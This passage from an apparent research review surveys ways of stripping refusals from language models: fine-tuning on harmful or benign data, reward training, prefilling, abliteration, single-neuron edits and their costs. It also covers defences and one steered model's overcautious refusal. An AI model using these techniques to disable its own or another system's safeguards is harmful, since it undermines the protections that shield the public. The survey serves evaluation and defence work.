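Control over training is the most restrictive of these requirements. In training by reward, the model repeatedly writes responses, a grader scores them, and the training process uses the scores to update the model's weights. The adversary has to either run this loop, including the gradient computation, on weights they hold, or find a service that trains a model against the customer's own grader.

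An adversary can easily get a judge. Russinovich and colleagues used a strong hosted model, whose provider might notice what it was scoring, but Liu and colleagues used an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which nobody monitors. When Liu and colleagues used a different judge, the attack success rate on one model fell only from 97% to 94%.

The method depends on sampling answers that differ in how firmly they refuse. If every answer in a group is the same flat refusal, they all get the same score, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model with fairly strong safety training. Their attack success rate was 84% at first, and reached 94% only when they sampled more answers to each request. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend against the method by training models to vary their answers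 to harmful requests as little as possible.

Reward-based training also requires more skill. Feng and colleagues assume an adversary who knows several reward-based training algorithms and can build or adapt a judge, neither of which is needed to copy ten examples into a fine-tuning service. If the judge is poorly designed, the model can learn to score highly without giving useful answers, so Russinovich and colleagues had to harden theirs against this.

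In return, training by reward leaves the adversary with a more capable model than fine-tuning on written answers does. Liu and colleagues tested their models on classification and school mathematics before and after each kind of training. Fine-tuning on written answers lowered the two Llama models' scores by 16% and 17%, more than the 10% loss that *TamperBench* allows. After training by reward, one of them scored 3% higher and the other 7% lower. The other three models kept their scores under both methods. Feng and colleagues gave the two approaches equal computing power and found that training by reward caused a 25% smaller loss on ordinary tasks. Training by reward also did 50% better on a test of complex harmful tasks that require specialist knowledge.

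Training by reward probably leaves a model more useful than training on written answers because it reinforces answers the model already produces, rather than teaching it to imitate someone else's. Liu and colleagues found that training by reward moved one model's output only about a sixth as far from the original as training on written answers did. The number of training examples is a misleading measure of the threat, since the method that used the least data left the most useful model.

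### When the training data is harmless

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its refusals, and their data contains nothing harmful. Refusals can weaken anyway, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. Xie and colleagues, Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026), and *SafeTune* (2026) have since measured the effect on newer models. *SafeTune* also describes software for finding and repairing such damage. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

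| Source | Model | Benign training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Everyday instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | Average of ten models | 52,000 everyday instructions | – | 38.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 100 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 75.4% |
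| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, small add-on trained | 100 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| *SafeTune* | Llama 3.2 3B | 8,000 medical consultations | 13.0% | 42.5% |

Apart from the medical case, all of these come from the same public collection of everyday instructions, so the content of the data can't explain why the results differ so much. The tests and judges also differ from study to study, so close comparisons between them are unreliable. But the two runs by Guo and colleagues used the same test. Training every weight in the model wrecked its refusals, while freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, a cheaper method that many companies use, left them intact.

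The lighter method protects less as the amount of training data grows. After 5,000 examples, the model trained that way complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no effect at 1,000 examples. On one of its tests, its three models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. The paper describes using the lighter method too, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and the 75.4%.

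In reaching that 75.4%, the model also lost a good deal of its ability. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of one fifth, so this would not count as successful removal by the 10% standard. Guo and colleagues call the loss mild, which better describes the other model they tested, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. Its compliance rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its exam score fell by only 6%. With 5,000 examples and all weights trained, Llama still complied with 71.2% of harmful requests, but its exam score dropped to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so few people would find its answers useful.

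Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on another 10,000 safety examples, which reduced its compliance to zero, but training on a hundred benign examples then raised it to 59.6%. With only 256 extra safety examples, compliance also started at zero but rose to 85.7%, higher than without the extra training.

The damage is also uneven across subjects. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, whichever benign dataset was used. The researchers suspected that developers had put less safety training into those subjects, but couldn't rule out that the pattern came from pretraining.

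A clinic that checked only the medical assistant's medical knowledge would have missed the loss of safety behavior. The assistant's score on a medical exam barely moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but it had started to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. *SafeTune* reports that a careful adjustment of the weights recovered much of the lost safety behavior in under five seconds. A cruder repair of the same kind left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and scoring 20.7% on the medical exam.

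### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed many explanations for why further training can remove safety behavior, and several could be true at once. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups them by whether they concern the model or the data. The explanations about the model are that its refusals are shallow and that it tends to revert to behavior learned in pretraining, which involves far more data than safety training. Some of the data explanations are about how closely the new data resembles the safety data, and others are about particular features of the new data's content.

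Some harmless examples happen to push a model's weights in the direction that undoes refusals. Training on them removes more refusals, but a model can lose most of its refusals without them. Guo and colleagues tested whether these few examples were responsible for the loss by training Llama 3.1 on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its refusals. The model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second method of choosing the least conflicting examples gave 66.7%.

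Guo and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model able to recognize danger but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. They tracked two internal signals, one for refusing and one for complying, as the model processed a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still built up, but the compliance signal built up sooner and ended higher. They also copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This figure is weak evidence of where the damage happened, because the last layer's state nearly determines the next word on its own.

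The ease of repair is better evidence for their view that the fine-tuned model still knows which requests are dangerous. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, and after 5,000 benign examples, 50 were enough. A model that had lost this knowledge could hardly relearn it from ten examples. Their evidence comes from two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, tested mainly in English, and larger models may behave differently.

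Deliberate removal seems harder to undo. Liu and colleagues tried to restore refusals in their stripped models with the same kind of reward training and failed, even though that training can teach refusals to a model that never had safety training. The need for variety may explain this as well, because if a model never refuses, there are no refusals to reward. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of repair on the same stripped models, so the contrast with the ten-example repair is only suggestive.

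Ordinary benign data is a poor choice for an adversary. It might remove most refusals or almost none, depending on how the training works, and when it does remove them, the model often loses much of its ability too. By contrast, labeled completions and training by reward have worked on nearly every model that researchers have tried, across many subjects. A company that fine-tunes on its own benign data has good reason to worry, because it can't tell in advance how the training will affect its model.

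Training sets designed to weaken refusals without containing anything harmful fall between accidental weakening and dependable removal. Xie and colleagues reached an average attack success rate of 94.8% with such a set, close to the 97.3% they got from openly harmful data. Wang and colleagues' set was less effective, raising the three models' harmfulness scores to between 2.1 and 2.8, compared with 4.6 to 4.7 for harmful data. They conclude that an example's danger depends on both its content and the change in behavior it requires of the model.

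### What a check on training data can still catch

Keeping harmful training data out of circulation can make removal harder, and Xie and colleagues note that many researchers don't publish their harmful datasets, for ethical reasons. Withholding the data now protects very little, at least when the adversary has the weights. An adversary who can train by reward needs only a request, which anyone can write, and one who prefers labeled completions can generate them with a model whose safety behavior has already been removed, as Liu and colleagues did for their comparison. Russinovich and colleagues withheld their code, but the training technique they adapted is widely used. Restricting data still makes sense when it contains dangerous knowledge, because training on requests without answers can't teach a model knowledge it never learned.

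The provider of a hosted model sees the training data and can search it for harmful answers. This works against labeled completions if the provider searches with a capable enough model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three common moderation tools over the 100 harmful answers from their attack. The best tool flagged 27, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. Such a search stops the simplest attack, so an adversary must find a service that trains by reward or design a less obvious dataset, both of which take more skill.

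A search for harmful answers finds nothing in a file of unlabeled prompts, because the model generates those answers only during training. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bait* that a customer can remove refusals this way on a commercial platform that trains by reward. They proposed that providers test whether the customer's grader gives harmful answers higher scores. A provider could also search for harmful requests, but a single mild one is easy to overlook, and some customers have good reasons to include such requests.

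A search for harmful content won't flag benign training data, whether or not the customer means harm. The provider can still act during training by mixing in safety examples. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to 100 harmful examples, the share of fully harmful answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the everyday instructions lowered the share from 31.8% to 22.1%. Both reduced rates are still far above the original model's, so this method reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

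The remaining option is to test the tuned model. Microsoft recommends running safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests whenever a team adapts a model. This is probably the most useful precaution for an honest company, since it would catch a case like the medical assistant's and the repair takes little work. But an adversary may be able to get a tuned model to pass, as Qi and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, so a provider can't treat a pass as proof that the model's refusals are intact.

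## Holding the weights: removal without any training

All the methods in the previous section train the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can often skip training and use prefilling or abliteration. Neither needs gradients or a collection of harmful answers.

### Writing the start of the reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the request and the reply so far. People who run a model on their own machine can write the first tokens themselves, and the model continues from there. If they start the reply with an agreement to help, the model is unlikely to refuse.

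To see why this works so well, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two parts:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\text{start}} \mid x) \times P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_{\text{start}}).$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it then finishes the answer. Safety training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts to comply once in 1,000 tries but then finishes the answer nine times out of ten. An ordinary user gets the harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries, while someone who writes the start of the answer for the model gets it nine times out of ten.

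Real models behave much like this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. The researchers gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The differences were large for the first few tokens and small after that. Starting the base Llama 2's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

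Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In training by reward, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful reply, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this effect, in which the changes from safety training stay concentrated near the start of the reply over repeated training steps.

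Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. The researchers who studied Llama 2 fine-tuned it on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer when the researchers had written its opening.

| Harmful tokens already written | Original Llama 2 | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
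| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model lost little of its general quality. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove its refusals, though in several cases it removed fewer of them.

These examples broke off within the first 100 tokens, and the protection weakens beyond that. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 harmful tokens, models with the deeper training refused about 40% of the time. After 100 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model whose safety training the researchers considered deep, refused less than 25% of the time.

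Still, deeper training makes an adversary's job harder, because the adversary must get a 500-token opening from another source, and an opening that long is already a good part of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. But this is a weak barrier, because models already stripped of safety behavior are free to download and can write such openings.

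Zhang and colleagues' own defense checks the model's internal activity as it writes and stops the reply if it turns harmful. With this defense, refusal rates were near 100% even after 2,500 harmful tokens. But the defense runs alongside the model, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

Newer training methods change more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard one, with much of the gain well past the opening. In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), the model assesses a request and commits to a decision before it replies. But when the researchers overwrote that decision, the safety of the reply changed too, and anyone who runs the model themselves can also overwrite it. The paper still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

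### Prefilling on recent models

The broadest test of prefilling is FAR.AI's *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), which tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers. The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if two automated judges both found it strongly helpful to someone planning harm.

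With the best single kind of opening, success rates were between 74% and just over 90% on most of the large recent models. An adversary who tried all the openings, making more than a hundred attempts per request, succeeded almost every time. The exception was the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Repeated attempts can also succeed against a weakly trained model without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers repeated them.

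Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. Some reasoning models were more resistant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered only 25% of requests under one general form of the attack, but at least 99% under another. The second form also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. An opening tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues wrote this opening with little effort, so these models' greater resistance mainly raises the skill an attacker needs, and only slightly.

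They also compared prefilling with abliteration. Abliterated versions of three models complied with 78% to 98% of the requests, roughly the same as prefilling with every opening available, but the quality of the answers differed more. Another model compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the answers from prefilling for gpt-oss-120b in 86.9% of cases, and the answers from abliteration for the two Qwen3-Next models in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. An evaluator who tests only one of the two methods could therefore underestimate what an adversary can get from a model.

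These requests needed little reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were factually correct. The results are strong evidence that prefilling gets past refusals and weaker evidence that it would help with a difficult technical project.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents what it has read so far as a list of thousands of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with equally many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the pattern is present. Researchers have found directions that correspond to a text's sentiment, its language and whether a statement is true.

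Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The pattern was stronger when a model read a harmful request than when it read a harmless one, but this could have been a side effect of reading about dangerous things. To test whether the pattern caused refusals, the researchers both strengthened and weakened it.

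Arditi and colleagues first erased the pattern while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. The researchers then added the pattern while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Since changing the pattern changed the models' behavior, the pattern must be a cause of refusal rather than a side effect. The researchers call it the refusal direction but note that it might represent harm or danger instead.

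Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. The adversary needs harmful requests to locate the direction, but no written answers to them and no training. In a separate test of 159 requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and with 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one because anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt.

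The edit barely affected the models' general abilities. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on a general knowledge exam and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on school mathematics. Any losses were far below the 10% that *TamperBench* allows. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

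### Is refusal more complicated than one direction?

Later research found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of such directions spanning up to five dimensions. They also found directions that are independent, meaning that erasing one doesn't change how strongly the others are present. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found one dominant direction in a version of Llama 3, along with smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller ones strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

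So far, an adversary doesn't seem to need to find and erase every one of these directions. In one small model, Wollschläger and colleagues removed more refusals by erasing four or more independent directions than by erasing the original one. But they needed gradients to find those directions, and the original one, which is easier to find, already worked well. The additional directions give a better-equipped adversary more options.

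*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech and questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more of everything, so they acted like a single control. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the direction for one kind of refusal often left the others in place, but erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds removed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in the three models tested.

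*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that erasing one direction was enough to remove safety refusals, though other refusals had a more complex structure. That complexity does little to help a defender, because an adversary has no need to remove other refusals, such as declining to answer incomplete questions.

Newer models have not become reliably harder to strip of safety behavior. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that whether the newer model was harder to strip depended on the pair, the method and the effort allowed.

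Developers can make this edit less effective. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more of the reply. These models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after abliteration, whereas refusal rates in ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The edit also damaged these models' abilities more, which makes the stripped versions less useful. However, *INSEP* (2026) points out that earlier defenses of this kind leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model, so another attack may still be able to exploit that difference. Models hardened against fine-tuning can also remain vulnerable to methods that use no gradients.

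Recognizing harm and refusing harmful requests also appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), which studies model safety across languages, describes work that found a different direction for each. A model may therefore answer a request that it still represents as harmful. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues observed that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognized danger but no longer refused.

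### How few weights refusal depends on

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models as critical for safety. Removing them destroyed safety behavior but left the models' usefulness largely intact. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reviews later studies and reports that removing 1% to 5% of neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, can badly weaken safety with little effect on general ability.

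In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) made seven models comply with 91.7% of harmful requests on average by overriding a single neuron in each, the fewest so far. The models had 1.7 to 70 billion weights and from hundreds of thousands to over two million neurons of the relevant kind. The crude version of this intervention lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 8.8 points, but a gentler version lowered them by only 0.6 and worked almost as well. Finding the neuron required calculating gradients, which anyone who holds the weights can do.

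Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons in the same model that could each disable refusals on their own, just as cutting any link breaks a chain. Disabling refusals through one neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron contains the model's whole capacity to refuse. The 3% figure estimates how much of the model takes part in refusing, which is consistent with a change to one neuron being enough to interrupt it.

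In four models whose base versions were available, the same neuron already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests before safety training. It could detect harmful requests about as accurately as a dedicated safety filter. Safety training seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal, which would help explain why such a small change can disconnect it.

### Safeguards that no longer work

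Once an adversary holds the weights, most of the protections around a hosted model stop working. The adversary can run the model without filters, a system prompt with safety rules, or a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

Interface limits and account bans have no effect either, because the adversary runs the model on their own machine and needs no account.

If the developer later releases a version with stronger refusals, existing copies stay unchanged, and an adversary has no reason to update. The developer also can't reliably find those copies. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, which makes it hard to trace their use or determine who is responsible for harm.

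An adversary who attacks a hosted model must find a new bypass after each fix, but one who holds the weights only has to remove the safety behavior once. If they share the modified model, nobody who downloads it has to repeat that work.

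## What removal costs in compute, money and skill

The cost of removing safety behavior depends heavily on the size of the model. In 2024, removing it from a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $2.50 in rented computing. In 2026, removing it from one of the strongest open-weight models cost about $4,400. Running such a large model can cost far more than that. Someone who downloads an already stripped copy pays nothing for the removal.

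### The early prices

Researchers measure computing work in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models.

In 2023, a small team removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 using one GPU and a budget of less than $200, including GPU rental. One engineer did most of the work. The modified model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability. Another team reported the same year that a hundred harmful examples and one GPU-hour were enough to remove safety behavior from smaller models from five organizations.

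A year later, Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, repeated the exercise on Meta's Llama 3 and timed it.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Rent for the GPU | Fastest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | 1 minute |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | 30 minutes |

Volkov says the newer methods are three to five times faster. That fits the small model, but the time for the large one fell by only a third. An adversary could remove the small model's safety behavior in 30 minutes on a free online computing service. Volkov says removal had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

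These prices exclude the training data. Volkov already had two private datasets from earlier projects, each made up of requests with written answers. One had about 18,000 examples, and a better one had about 5,000. Someone without such data would have had to write, buy or generate the answers, though other researchers have since succeeded with far fewer examples.

The stripped models scored almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice exams. They complied with harmful requests about as often as models under the best jailbreaks of the time, but Volkov judged the quality of the answers only by eye. The times and prices are therefore better established than the usefulness of the harmful answers.

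### Where the savings came from

Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes of memory to train every weight of a model with 65 billion weights, or about 12 bytes per weight. The weights usually take two bytes each, and most of the rest holds gradients and the running records that training keeps for every weight it adjusts. A data-center GPU of the kind Volkov used has at most 80 gigabytes, so an adversary would have needed at least ten, linked together.

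The largest saving came from leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. This cuts the number of weights in training by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the memory needed for gradients and optimizer records shrinks with it. Computation falls much less than memory, because the GPU still has to pass every example through the whole frozen model. Volkov therefore overstates the saving when he suggests that the cost of training falls by about as much as the number of trained weights.

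Engineers also found they could store the frozen weights in a quarter of the space with no measurable loss. For the 65-billion-weight model, that reduces 130 gigabytes to about 33, which fits on one GPU with memory left over. Better scheduling of data movement inside the chip then made training about eight times faster.

Companies use these techniques every day to adapt models cheaply, so a defender can't expect anyone to withhold them. The techniques also keep improving. One of the newer methods Volkov tested cuts the number of trained weights by a further factor of 10 to 30. Abliteration trains no weights, so it needs only enough compute to run the model on sample requests and look for the best edit. In 2024 Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

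That forecast was for a given model, but the strongest open-weight models have also grown larger. Removing safety behavior from the best available model can therefore become more expensive even while the price for any particular model falls.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

The most detailed public price for removing safety behavior from a model near the frontier comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They examined an open-weight model that Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) released in August 2026. They found that it could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

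*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, breaks this range down by method. GLM-5.3 normally refuses when openly asked to attack a critical system. Anthropic's team tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each, in a simulated environment.

| Method | What it requires | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story | Ordinary queries | 64% |
| Prefilling the model's reasoning | Control over how its output begins | 92% |
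| Abliteration | Weights and computing power | 100% |

Fifty runs give only rough estimates. The true rate for the cover story could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The other two methods differ by four runs out of 50, which could be chance. But the prefilling result is in line with FAR.AI's tests of other large recent models.

Abliterating GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400 at $2 an hour. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The model did no worse on science questions, so by that measure the removal easily meets the 10% standard. But for a model whose danger lies in hacking, comparing how well it builds attacks before and after the edit is more important.

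Vonk also reports an estimate, from a footnote in Anthropic's analysis, that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. Vonk uses this estimate in the post's summary, but Anthropic's own removal cost $4,400.

Even the lower figure is about 800 times the GPU time Volkov needed to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight Llama, although Anthropic's method involves no training. GLM-5.3's size must explain part of the difference, and trial and error probably explains much of the rest, since Anthropic expects experience to cut the time by nearly three quarters.

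Both prices cover only computing. If the work took a specialist two weeks at, say, $100 an hour, wages would add $8,000, more than the cost of the GPUs.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so evidence that open weights are dangerous helps its business. It has also accused Zhipu of copying Claude. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, notes that the analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and says this request "can be genuine concern and convenient at the same time."

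The other side has commercial interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) sets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, against Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells chips, which people need to run open models on their own hardware.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, which is the part of their analysis most favorable to Anthropic. According to Vonk, though, only the cover story compared the two models' training, and Claude did refuse it. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow prefilling, and customers can't abliterate a model without its weights. The result is good evidence that keeping the weights private blocks two of the three methods, but it is little help in judging how long Claude's refusals would last if someone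 stole its weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that evaluates AI models and has none to sell. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, "mixed". Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 more harshly, describing it as released "without meaningful safeguards". The two verdicts do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different models and because a model can refuse ordinary users fairly well even if its refusals are cheap to remove.

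How much an adversary gets for the $4,400 depends on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which Anthropic and CAISI both tested. Anthropic gave the model 410 attempts to build a complete attack from a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser. It succeeded 50 times, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release as too dangerous. CAISI found a wider gap on the same benchmark, where GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model 100%. On a harder benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

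According to Vonk, CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives credit for partial success, while Anthropic counts only complete attacks. By either measure, an adversary who removes GLM-5.3's safety behavior gets something close to the hacking ability that the leading American companies offer only to vetted customers.

### When removal is worth paying for

GLM-5.3 complied with a cover story in 64% of runs, and a cover story costs nothing. Someone who needs help once can simply try again, and on their own machine nobody is counting the refusals. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

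$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 64% success rate per try, at least one of three independent tries succeeds about 95% of the time. Real tries may not be independent, because a model that refuses a request once may be more likely to refuse it again. Even so, an adversary who needs only a handful of answers and has time to ask repeatedly gains little by spending the $4,400.

Removing safety behavior is more useful to someone who wants the model to work unattended for long periods. Suppose a project has ten points at which the model might refuse, and one refusal stops it. If the chance of getting past each point is 64%, the project gets past all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance is 92%, it does so 43% of the time, and with a model that never refuses, it always does. The ten points are hypothetical, and a well-designed system could retry after a refusal, but the example shows why reliable removal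 matters most for automated attacks.

Even if removing a model's safety behavior takes a lot of compute, money or skill, an evaluator can't conclude that the model is safe. Testing should start with the easiest method that gets the adversary what they want, which for GLM-5.3 is often a cover story or prefilling.

### Running the model afterwards

A stripped model needs the same hardware as the original. The main requirement is memory, because the whole model normally has to be loaded at once. A model with $N$ weights stored in $b$ bits each needs at least

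$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes, plus some working space. The largest model in the table is hypothetical.

| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |

An ordinary laptop can run a compressed version of the first of these. The last needs a data-center server, and so does GLM-5.3, whose weights come in 141 files, as Vonk points out. Few individuals own such servers, but many companies rent them out by the hour.

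At the $2 per GPU-hour in Anthropic's estimate, a server with eight GPUs costs $16 an hour, $384 a day and nearly $12,000 a month. The entire cost of removal in that estimate would pay for about eleven and a half days of server time. Eight GPUs is an assumption, and a larger server would use up the money faster. Running the model is therefore the main expense for an adversary who wants to use a very large one for months.

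A single task can be much cheaper. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, spent eight hours turning a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. Vonk reports that this would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices for its hosted version. An adversary with a copy stripped of its safety behavior can't use Zhipu's servers and would have to rent their own, which costs more per task unless they keep the machine busy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the predecessor, GLM-5.2, cost roughly half as much to run as comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

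The hardware requirement also falls over time. Volkov cites three models that score about 68% on the same general knowledge exam: the first Llama, with 65 billion weights; Llama 3, with 8 billion; and Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion. Phi-3 is 17 times smaller than the first Llama and came out little more than a year later. Exam scores don't measure everything a large model can do, and hacking ability may be harder to fit into a small model. But a safeguard that relies on a model being too big for most people to run will work only for a limited time.

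### One payer, many users

Most adversaries have no reason to pay these prices themselves, because whoever removes the refusals can publish the result. With Volkov's methods, the change fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. The 70-billion-weight model itself takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, over a thousand times as much.

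If $R$ is the cost of removal, $n$ the number of people who use the result, $r$ the hourly cost of running the model and $t$ the hours each person runs it, the average cost per user is

$$\frac{R}{n} + rt.$$

Take Anthropic's $4,400 for $R$, and suppose each user rents the eight-GPU server for one day.

| Users | Removal cost per user | Running cost per user | Removal as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
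| 1 | $4,400 | $384 | 92% |
| 10 | $440 | $384 | 53% |
| 100 | $44 | $384 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $4.40 | $384 | 1% |
| 100,000 | $0.04 | $384 | 0.01% |

If a thousand users split the cost of removal, a defense that made removal ten times as expensive would raise each user's share from $4.40 to $44, still a small fraction of what they spend on running the model. The same defense might be enough to deter a lone adversary, who would have to pay the full $44,000.

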